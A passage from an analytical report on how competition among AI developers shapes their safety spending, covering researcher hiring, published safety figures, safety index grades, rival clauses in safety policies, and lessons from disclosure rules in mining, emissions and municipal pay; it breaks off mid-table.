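One view is that researchers follow pay, computing power and the chance to work on the best model. If so, a developer that slows down for safety loses its best people to a faster competitor, which weakens its next model and drives more researchers away. The opposing view is that many researchers care what their work is for and will accept less money from an employer they trust, so a developer that cuts safety work has more trouble recruiting.

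Leike's case doesn't fit neatly into either view, because he wanted computing power for safety research. A developer that gives its safety team more computing power attracts people like him but may put off a capability researcher who wanted the same chips. Both arguments can therefore be true within one company, each for different people.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and found that 68% wanted the field to give safety research more priority. This is weak evidence about how researchers choose employers, because respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, many worked at universities, and they answered in 2019, before today's salaries and the rise of the current leading companies. The survey also excluded people who built products without publishing.

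*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that the values of staff and leaders may lead companies to do more safety research than their corporate incentives would suggest. If so, the share of a developer's research devoted to safety depends partly on whom it hired years ago, and it could fall as less committed people join, even if nobody decides to cut it.

Open letters show people acting on their values, though mostly people who feel strongly. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, asked developers to protect staff who raise concerns about risk. Six signed anonymously, which suggests that speaking out seemed risky, so silence from other employees doesn't show that they were content.

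During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided* (2026), a letter asking their leaders to refuse the demands that Anthropic had refused. They compared their employers with Anthropic on the limits each company set, rather than on their models, and asked them to move towards its stricter limits. However, the signatories were a small fraction of Google's workforce, and signing a letter is a much weaker threat than resigning.

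An earlier letter, written after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, looks less favorable to safety. In it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They sided with him even though the board's legal duty was to OpenAI's charitable mission, not to its investors. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. They may also have trusted Altman, or found it hard to refuse when almost every colleague had signed, so it is unclear from the letter which motive was strongest.

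Public resignations are better evidence of sincerity when the person leaving gives something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. *The New York Times* reported that he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions there. These accounts leave out people who left quietly for better pay, stayed to argue from inside, or never applied.

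A reputation for safety could let a developer pay some researchers less. As a rough illustration, suppose it employs 1,000 researchers at an average of $1 million a year, and a fifth of them would accept 10% less to work somewhere they consider safe. The developer saves $20 million a year. If it spends $10 billion on computing power for research, moving 1% of that to safety takes $100 million from other work, and the wage savings would cover only a fifth of that. The benefit would have to come mainly from attracting a few exceptional people whom money alone could not attract, and a handful of them might well be worth more than $100 million.

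### Comparison without lost customers

A rival's success can hurt a developer even if nobody ranks the two, because customers switch. After a rival's release, a developer's value can fall because investors expect it to lose profit to the rival, and also because they think less of its managers. Only the second effect comes from the pressure of comparison, and Taboga's figures show only the total fall. For Zhipu AI, the expected loss of profit was probably large, because it sold models much like Kimi K3 to similar customers.

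A cleaner test would use a rival whose product the developer's customers can't buy, perhaps because of trade restrictions. If the developer's shares still fell, J would be a more likely explanation than D, although investors might also expect the restrictions to end. The closest evidence for J is qualitative. Kitson reported that investors compared OpenAI with Anthropic when they questioned OpenAI's valuation, but nobody has estimated how much of OpenAI's lower target came from that comparison. Investors do compare developers, but most of the measured effect could be ordinary competition for customers. J also matters less where founders control the votes.

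Comparison between developers works more directly in the labour market, because a researcher can usually take only one full-time job. A developer can lose a researcher to a better offer elsewhere even if its own sales, pay and working conditions haven't changed. DeepSeek sought outside capital partly to respond to such offers. Most of this pressure probably favours capability, since it depends on what nearly all researchers value, while the clearest evidence of a preference for safety comes from researchers who already work on it.

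That preference may also widen the gap in safety staffing between developers. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers, 80 of whom work on safety, and 30 safety researchers leave one company for the other because they trust it more. Safety researchers then make up about 10.7% of the research staff at the company they joined and about 5.2% at the company they left, while their total number stays the same. The company they left may not fall in any capability ranking, so its managers have little reason to win them back unless those who left explain their reasons publicly or are hard to replace.

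## What AI developers spend on safety, and what their policies say about rivals

Almost no AI developer publishes how many safety researchers it employs, so outsiders usually could not see the effect if 30 of them moved from one developer to another. The available figures come from pledges, blog posts, a former employee and a survey, and each measures something different.

### Figures on computing power, staff and money

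In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team called Superalignment, which would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. That month, people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike also complained publicly that the team was short of computing power. OpenAI has not published how much the team received.

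The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, which later grew. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 chips. If OpenAI had delivered them all, the team would have held 5% of the company's computing power in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. About half of the 2025 total served customers, so the same chips would have made up 2.4% of what OpenAI used for research and training that year. If the pledge also covered chips on order, all these percentages would be higher.

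The table lists the figures that have a traceable source.

| Developer | Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 20%, pledged | Computing power secured by that date |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16 people, down from about 30 | Staff working on the safety of AGI |
| OpenAI Foundation | March 2026 | At least $1 billion within a year | Charitable spending, partly on AI resilience |
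| Anthropic | May 2024 | About 8% | Employees in work related to security |
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | Growth of 39% in 2023 and 37% so far in 2024 | Size of its AGI safety and alignment team |
| Meta | September 2021 | $13 billion since 2016 | Safety and security, mostly on its social networks |
| Z.ai | July 2026 | More than 10 people | Technical staff in product safety |

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the August 2024 count in an interview with *Fortune*. He counted the people he regarded as working on AGI safety, and a colleague with a different definition might have reached another number. Anthropic's 8% covers security work, such as stopping thieves from copying a model, which is only one part of safety investment. Google DeepMind's team nearly doubled in under two years, but the team's share of the company's researchers can't be worked out from its growth rate. Meta spent most of its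 $13 billion on policing posts on Facebook and Instagram, long before it had a frontier model.

A survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, answered "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as filters, rather than longer-term research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no headcount. xAI didn't complete the survey, and the institute's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

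No frontier developer appears to give a figure for safety spending in a prospectus or annual report. Alphabet and Meta each report research and development as a single total that also covers products such as phones and headsets. The ten main points that Mowshowitz drew from Anthropic's prospectus include $131 billion of cash on hand and roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, but no figure for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's effort on AI risks only as "a substantial fraction" of its work.

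Published research is a rough substitute for spending figures. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to sort publications by title into safety and other topics, and estimated the safety share over time at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The sample included 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. If 30% of OpenAI's posts were about safety, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 10 percentage points either way at the 90% level. The posts cover ten years, so figures for a single year are far less certain. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because the standard for including a paper in an index is lower than the standard for putting a post on a company's front page.

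Secrecy distorts this measure as well. Suppose a developer writes 20 papers on safety and 80 on capability. If it publishes only half the capability papers, its published safety share rises from 20% to 33%, although its research hasn't changed. Developers have become more secretive about capability research, so this measure probably makes them look more careful than they are.

Some widely repeated percentages are not usable evidence of what AI developers spend on safety. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others wrote in *Science* in 2024 that an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. That estimate counts papers rather than money and covers the whole field, including universities, so it can't show what any developer spends. Other figures for what "the industry" spends on safety come with no company, year or definition, so nobody can check them.

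Even the traceable numbers can't be used to rank developers, let alone show a trend, because each comes from a different year and they mix promises with actual staffing, shares with growth rates, and security with alignment.

### Grades instead of budgets

The AI Safety Index is the most regular comparison of developers on safety. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies, using company documents, test results and the survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company against an absolute standard in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

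Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. The table gives overall scores for the six companies that appear in all four editions.

| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
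| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 1.48 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 2.01 |

The six scores have grown further apart overall, with their standard deviation rising from 0.50 in 2024 to 0.74 in Summer 2026. The top three may be converging, since their range fell from 0.81 to 0.65, but they have also pulled away from the rest. The third-placed company led the fourth by 0.21 points in 2024 and by 0.69 in 2026. A peer norm may therefore exist among the three leading developers but not the others.

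Small changes in a company's score mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in the latest edition because its score slipped by 0.03, which took it just below the boundary. If the seven reviewers' grades for a company had a standard deviation of half a point, their average would have a standard error of about 0.19. Outsiders can't calculate the real figure because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. xAI's score fell by 0.52, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

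The editions are only roughly comparable, because the institute has changed its panel and some of its indicators. A more basic problem is that the index measures disclosure and agreement with the institute as well as precaution. Companies gain credit for answering the survey, and another indicator is whether they endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A secretive developer with a large safety team could score below an open one with a small team. The scores are better evidence of what companies show outsiders than of what they spend.

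The index is also an attempt to use relative performance pressure to improve safety. The Future of Life Institute says in its summary that it aims to make practices comparable so that companies' reputations suffer if they fall behind. Meta has improved in every edition, as would be expected if this pressure worked, but xAI has returned to about where it began. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that both companies were among those with the worst grades in the Winter 2025 edition on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. Six months later, both received an F in that area.

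### Clauses that refer to rivals

A developer's safety policy typically names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer will apply when a model has them. A rival clause is a passage that lets those safeguards depend on what competitors do. The table compares five developers. The wording for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta comes from their 2025 policies, and Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised theirs.

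| Developer and policy | What triggers the clause | What it permits or requires | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards | Weaker safeguards in that area, still stronger than the rival's | Public acknowledgement |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | High industry-wide risk that Anthropic's own models add little to | Going ahead despite the risk | Published analysis, with board and trust approval if the argument is central |
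| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Not adopting some of its own recommended protections | None specific to the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other tools already make the same harm possible | A lower risk rating for Meta's model | None specific to the clause |
| xAI | No clear trigger | Thresholds don't determine releases in any case | None |

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. Before weakening its own safeguards in response to a rival, the company must confirm that the rival's action has raised the danger and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also share information to support its claim that it is still more protective than the rival.

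These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match, but several developers could each satisfy them and still do harm together. Once one careless company has raised the risk, each of the others can judge its own addition to be small. A developer that promises to stay just above the least careful rival is also measuring itself against that rival. In the three-developer model, this kind of comparison lowered the average safety share even when developers were not ranked on capability.

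Rivals also affect Meta's 2025 policy, though less obviously, through its definition of danger. Meta placed a model in the highest category if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which a model can't do if a competitor has already released one with the same ability. Meta could therefore keep all its commitments while adjusting its safeguards to match its competitors'. There is a good reason to measure risk this way, since withholding a model prevents little harm when an equally dangerous one is freely available. But another developer can use the same reasoning to justify releasing its own model by citing Meta's.

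xAI hardly needs such a clause. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to a decision about release, so xAI has few firm requirements for a rival's conduct to loosen.

### How Anthropic's commitments depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers competitors in the most detail of the five policies. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company declines to follow alone. An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' conduct creates an obligation.

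The first arises if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such a model could, roughly, replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up progress through its work on AI. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, and would delay development until it had that argument or no longer believed its lead was significant. This resembles a result from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take more precautions when its lead is wider.

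The second obligation applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic would then match or exceed their level of protection and delay if necessary. The third applies if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic would then make a serious effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay anything.

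The appendix contains no commitment to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation that worries most people. The second obligation could also easily fail to apply, because it requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors. If five rivals were close to a highly capable model and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to show that it was safe, there would be only a 33% chance that all five could. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

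Anthropic also remains free to pause in other circumstances and promises to consider doing so. If it goes ahead partly because competitors' models would impose the risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with those competitors and an account of its efforts to get governments to act. Where that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These requirements make it harder to go ahead but don't prohibit it.

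### From binding promises to conditional ones

AI developers' policies included clauses about rivals before the recent dispute over them. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote to its policy reserving the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind's policy had similar language by February 2025, and OpenAI added some to its own in April.

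OpenAI's stated reason was that a competitor's unprotected model would raise the background risk and limit how much good OpenAI's own safeguards could do. It wrote that it kept the condition about staying more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the company, told *Fortune* that the change showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governed its decisions. The clause alone doesn't prove that, since OpenAI could have written it as a precaution and never used it. But by including it, OpenAI told rivals in advance that it might respond to their carelessness by weakening its own safeguards.

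Anthropic's change in February 2026 went further. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 removed that commitment.

In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The second was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that it could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. To support the third, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable states to be "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

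Only part of this concerns rivals, since uncertain tests and foreign intelligence services would also trouble a company with no competitors. In the policy itself, however, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic was blunter in its comments to the press, citing "heightened competition" to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

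In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have taken the policy as a promise by Anthropic to bind itself. In the discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, one critic replied that Anthropic's employees had encouraged that reading. He said that in many conversations they had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises and told him to hold the company to it.

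Both accounts can be accurate. Anthropic had reserved the right in writing to change course, and the policy earned it trust partly because people did not expect it to use that right. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that critics also worry that no other company will keep a burdensome promise if Anthropic can't. This effect on rivals could matter more than any immediate change at Anthropic, because a promise eases competitors' fears only while they believe it.

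Anthropic replaced the commitment partly with public targets, which it grades itself. Some have led to completed work. For example, Anthropic planned to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists that goal as completed on 6 October. But a target the company expects to reach is easier to keep than a promise to stop, so completing one early doesn't show what Anthropic would do when safety and speed conflict.

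The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause even if rivals did not, and that some had cited competitors. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the policies' wording, which still requires Anthropic to justify the risks of its models and bars OpenAI from meaningfully increasing the overall danger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more cautiously that voluntary safeguards had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

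AI developers' support for slowing down has also become conditional. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each proposal required several companies in several countries to stop together on terms they could verify, and that no company offered to go first.

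### Whether anyone has used the clauses

No developer is publicly known to have lowered a safeguard under a rival clause. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, had "not yet arisen". OpenAI's policy requires it to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. It has announced none, which is reasonable evidence that it has made none, provided it follows this rule. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose clauses don't require one. Under Meta's 2025 definition, a competitor's release could lower a model's risk rating without outsiders recognising that a clause had been used.

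A clause can also affect safety spending without anyone invoking it. An executive who knows that the company may later relax an expensive safeguard has less reason to start building it now. A decision to wait would not be announced and would show up only as a smaller budget.

Anthropic recently held back more than its written obligations required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and set itself a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The policy lets Anthropic pause outside the three listed situations, so this doesn't mean it judged itself clearly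 ahead.

The pause complicates Mowshowitz's view, drawn from the prospectus a month earlier, that Anthropic would slow down only with the rest of the industry. It shows that a developer can drop a promise to act alone and later act alone anyway. Investors didn't obviously object. Parekh relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had fallen below its offer price the week before. A few weeks' delay is also a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the original policy.

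### Why the policies resemble each other

Anthropic published the first of these safety policies in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. All use some version of the same structure, in which dangerous capabilities trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic counts this as a success, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. That description fits OpenAI, which took three months, better than Google DeepMind, which took eight.

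The order in which developers published their safety policies is consistent with imitation, and few laws could explain the early policies, but governments were already pressing the companies. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from them in July 2023, and the British government asked them to publish safety policies before its summit that November. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Meta released its policy and xAI released a draft in that final month, so the deadline explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does.

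Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, argues on these grounds that similar frameworks may reflect shared regulatory pressure and don't prove that Anthropic led its rivals to raise their standards. His explanation is stronger now that California, New York and the European Union require large developers to publish such frameworks. The Future of Life Institute also linked the fuller versions of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines. But regulation and imitation can work together. Anthropic says its policy helped inform those laws, and if so, lawmakers extended its practice to companies that might never have copied it voluntarily.

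Companies that hire from the same small community or share advisers could write similar policies even if their managers don't study their rivals. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Leike is one of several safety researchers who have since moved between the two. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, advised Anthropic on its first policy and publicly encouraged other developers to write their own.

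Developers may also have responded to the same evidence. Anthropic activated stronger protection against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for a new product two months later. Imitation could explain the close timing, but so could the similar level of biological knowledge that both companies' models were reaching. Leary and Roberts faced the same difficulty, known as the reflection problem, when they studied company debt.

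Developers are more likely to have copied the rival clause from each other than their policies as a whole. The clause is an exemption, not a safeguard. No law required it and no test result showed a need for it, yet three leading developers had included one by April 2025, within about six months of Anthropic's footnote. The developers could still have reached it through similar reasoning or similar caution among their lawyers.

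### A race to the top or to the bottom

Amodei uses "race to the top" to describe competition in which one developer shows that a responsible practice is possible and rivals adopt it to avoid losing staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had decided their choice. He reports that rivals then take more interest in the practice, but gives no count of cases. The opposing claim is that competition weakens precautions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told the *Los Angeles Times* in December 2025 that the lack of regulation puts AI companies in a race to the bottom (article carried by Magzter).

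Both claims predict that developers' policies will come to resemble each other, so resemblance supports neither. In a race to the top, the least careful developers should catch up with the most careful, and costly safeguards should spread even where no law requires them. In a race to the bottom, the most careful developers should relax their safeguards after rivals gain on them, and cheap or visible measures should last longer than expensive ones.

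The record is mixed. From 2024 to Winter 2025, the six companies' average index score rose by 0.49, and some rivals adopted filters against biological weapons like those Anthropic had developed. Since then, the average has fallen by 0.11, and four leading developers have retreated from the most demanding promise, which was to stop while others continue. The Summer 2026 grades don't show the weaker companies catching up as a group, because Meta improved but xAI and Z.ai fell back.

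The pattern fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of competing tasks better than it fits either slogan. Developers have published longer documents, which customers, regulators and graders can see, while loosening commitments that would slow them down in a race. The theory would also predict less effort on safety work that outsiders can't observe, but no figures exist for that work.

Dubach proposes a different test, which compares how fast new capabilities and safety practices spread between developers. He judged that capabilities were spreading faster up to May 2026. This comparison helps show whether safety is keeping up, but it is less useful for detecting a race to the top. Rivals can study a released model's abilities by using it but can't see most of the testing behind it, so capabilities might spread faster even if every developer were eager to copy good safety practices. Mowshowitz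 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a developer that stays at the frontier to set an example also pushes its rivals to go faster. Even a successful race to the top could therefore leave safety further behind capability.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written that some of their safeguards may depend on what competitors do. This is direct evidence that they take one another into account, but not of how much they spend on safety. A developer could loosen a promise while hiring more safety researchers, or keep every promise while cutting the safety team's share of computing power. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether safety spending rose or fell after a change such as Anthropic's in February 2026 without comparable budgets from before and after it.

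## Disclosure of safety investment

A law requiring developers to publish their safety budgets would give researchers the figures they lack. It would also let investors, staff and rivals compare developers' safety spending, which could raise that spending or keep it close to what is typical among their peers. In other fields, governments have forced companies and public bodies to publish figures that were private or hard to find, and economists have compared these organisations with similar ones that faced no new rule.

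### Mines, smokestacks and city halls

The closest case is a mine safety provision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an American law mainly about finance. It requires companies that own mines to tell investors about safety violations, penalties and deaths in their regular reports, as the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) explains. The mine safety regulator already posted such records on its website, so the law mostly changed where investors would see them.

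Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners didn't. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that slower work was part of the tradeoff for safety. Mine owners report injuries themselves and could have hidden some, but inspectors write the citations, and those fell by a similar amount.

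Investors responded to the filings. The median share price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points worse when it appeared in a company's filing as well as on the regulator's website than when it appeared only on the website. After the most serious safety orders, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much if the company had filed a notice about the order. A safety figure in a developer's annual report might therefore have more effect than the same figure on its website. The average mine became safer, but Chicago Booth doesn't report whether dangerous mines caught up with safe ones.

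Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, studied how American industrial facilities changed their emissions after the data became public. From 2010, thousands of these facilities had to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which first published the data in January 2012. Tomar compared them with Canadian facilities, which had been reporting under their own program since 2004. After publication, American facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to Canadian ones. Differences in emissions between facilities in the same industry also shrank, by 20% on one measure and 31% on another.

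The timing of the data helps to show that comparison with peers was a cause. In 2012, managers could see their peers' emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Facilities that had emitted more per unit of output than their peers in 2010 made larger cuts in 2012. When Tomar included both years, the 2011 data did not significantly predict the cuts. If dirty facilities had been catching up on their own, the 2011 data should have predicted the cuts better than the 2010 data. Facilities also adopted more of the industrial processes that their cleaner peers used and fewer of those that their dirtier peers used, although this test had no Canadian comparison.

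Facilities therefore moved towards the better performers and not just towards the middle. But burning less fuel saves money, so the manager of a clean facility has no reason to burn more after learning that others do. Safety spending, by contrast, is an expense, so a developer that learns it spends more than its peers may see a chance to save money by cutting back.

Tomar found no strong evidence that pressure from capital markets, customers or the general public drove the fall in emissions. However, facilities cut emissions by about 5 percentage points more if their state's senators had a record of supporting climate laws, which suggests that owners feared regulation. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Tomar contrasts these findings with those of the mine study, which are consistent with closer scrutiny by investors.

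Disclosing a figure can lower it when the audience dislikes a high number, as happened with city managers' pay in California. In July 2010, the *Los Angeles Times* revealed that Bell, a city of 35,000 people, was paying its city manager close to $800,000 a year. The state then made every city post its salaries online. *Does Transparency Lead to Pay Compression?* (Mas, 2014) compared cities that disclosed their manager's pay for the first time with the 63% that had already done so. Pay fell by about 7% in the newly disclosing cities, and managers became about 75% more likely to quit.

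The cuts fell mainly on managers who earned more than $200,000, whether or not their jobs justified it. Mas predicted each manager's pay from the city's population, average income and number of employees. Managers who earned less than predicted lost as much as those who earned more than predicted. The best-paid posts then became harder to fill. In newly disclosing cities that had paid at least $200,000, the average vacancy rose from 100 to 153 days, while in similar cities that had already disclosed, it fell from 122 to 109.

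Managers' average pay therefore fell, but its spread across California's cities did not change between 2009 and 2012. This is a weak test of convergence, because most cities had published their figures before the rule. Voters apparently objected to large salaries rather than to waste, which is the more worrying result for AI. Shareholders could likewise object to a large safety budget, even when a developer's models are dangerous enough to justify it.

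The effect of publishing executives' pay is harder to predict. Mas mentions speculation that public anger has held pay down, but notes that there is little quantitative evidence. Competition could instead push pay up. Cullen, an economist at Harvard Business School who reviewed research on pay transparency, reports that workers negotiate higher pay when they can see what other employers offer, and that employers compete harder on wages. Boards might respond similarly if they thought that paying below the median made their companies look second-rate. For example, if four companies pay their chief executives $4 million, $6 million, $8 million and $10 million, and the lower two raise pay to the median of $7 million while the others leave it unchanged, the average rises from $7 million to $8 million and the gap between highest and lowest halves to $3 million.

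In this example, publication raises the average because boards mind being below the norm but not above it. The emissions and salary studies also suggest that the audience's wishes matter. Emissions fell more under senators who favored climate laws. Similarly, city managers' pay fell only in cities where Barack Obama had won more than half the vote in 2008, which Mas uses as a sign that residents disliked large salaries. The effect of a published safety figure would thus depend on whether its readers wanted more safety or lower costs.

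### What developers must disclose now

None of the main disclosure rules for AI developers requires a figure for safety spending. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | In force? | What developers publish | What they send only to authorities | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Reports of serious incidents | Not required |
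| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks and reports on models | Reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours | Not required |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, for developers that sign it | Summaries of safety documents, where needed | Full frameworks and model reports | Not required |
| US securities law | Yes | Important risks and total research spending | Nothing specific to AI safety | No separate figure |

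New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. They must report incidents such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, if someone dies or is injured as a result. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so investors won't be able to use them to compare developers.

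Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million in under eight minutes. Most of the deterrent would have to come from damage to a developer's reputation, and secret reports make that difficult.

Chip Dispatch also reports that a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the think tank AEI, describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

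The European code is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Signatories agree to give the people responsible for severe risks adequate staff, money and computing power. This comes closer to regulating safety spending than anything in the American rules, though signatories don't have to publish the amounts.

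Under American securities law, a listed developer must report its safety budget separately from its total research spending only if leaving it out would mislead investors. Congress requires more of mine owners, who must disclose safety violations "regardless of materiality", in the words of IAS Plus' *SEC Issues Final Rule on Mine Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2012), meaning even violations too small to affect an investor's decision. Congress could require safety figures from listed AI developers on the same terms, but the rule wouldn't apply to private companies such as OpenAI until they went public.

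Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026, though lawmakers were considering bills that would. A bipartisan House draft would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would override state laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). New York is still preparing to enforce its law, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to do so (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

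### One budget, two safety shares

A spending figure would be useful only if every developer calculated it the same way. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each spend $10 billion a year on research and divide it identically. The table shows how each company classifies the money, in millions of dollars.

| Item | Amount | Alder's treatment | Birch's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities | 400 | Safety | Safety |
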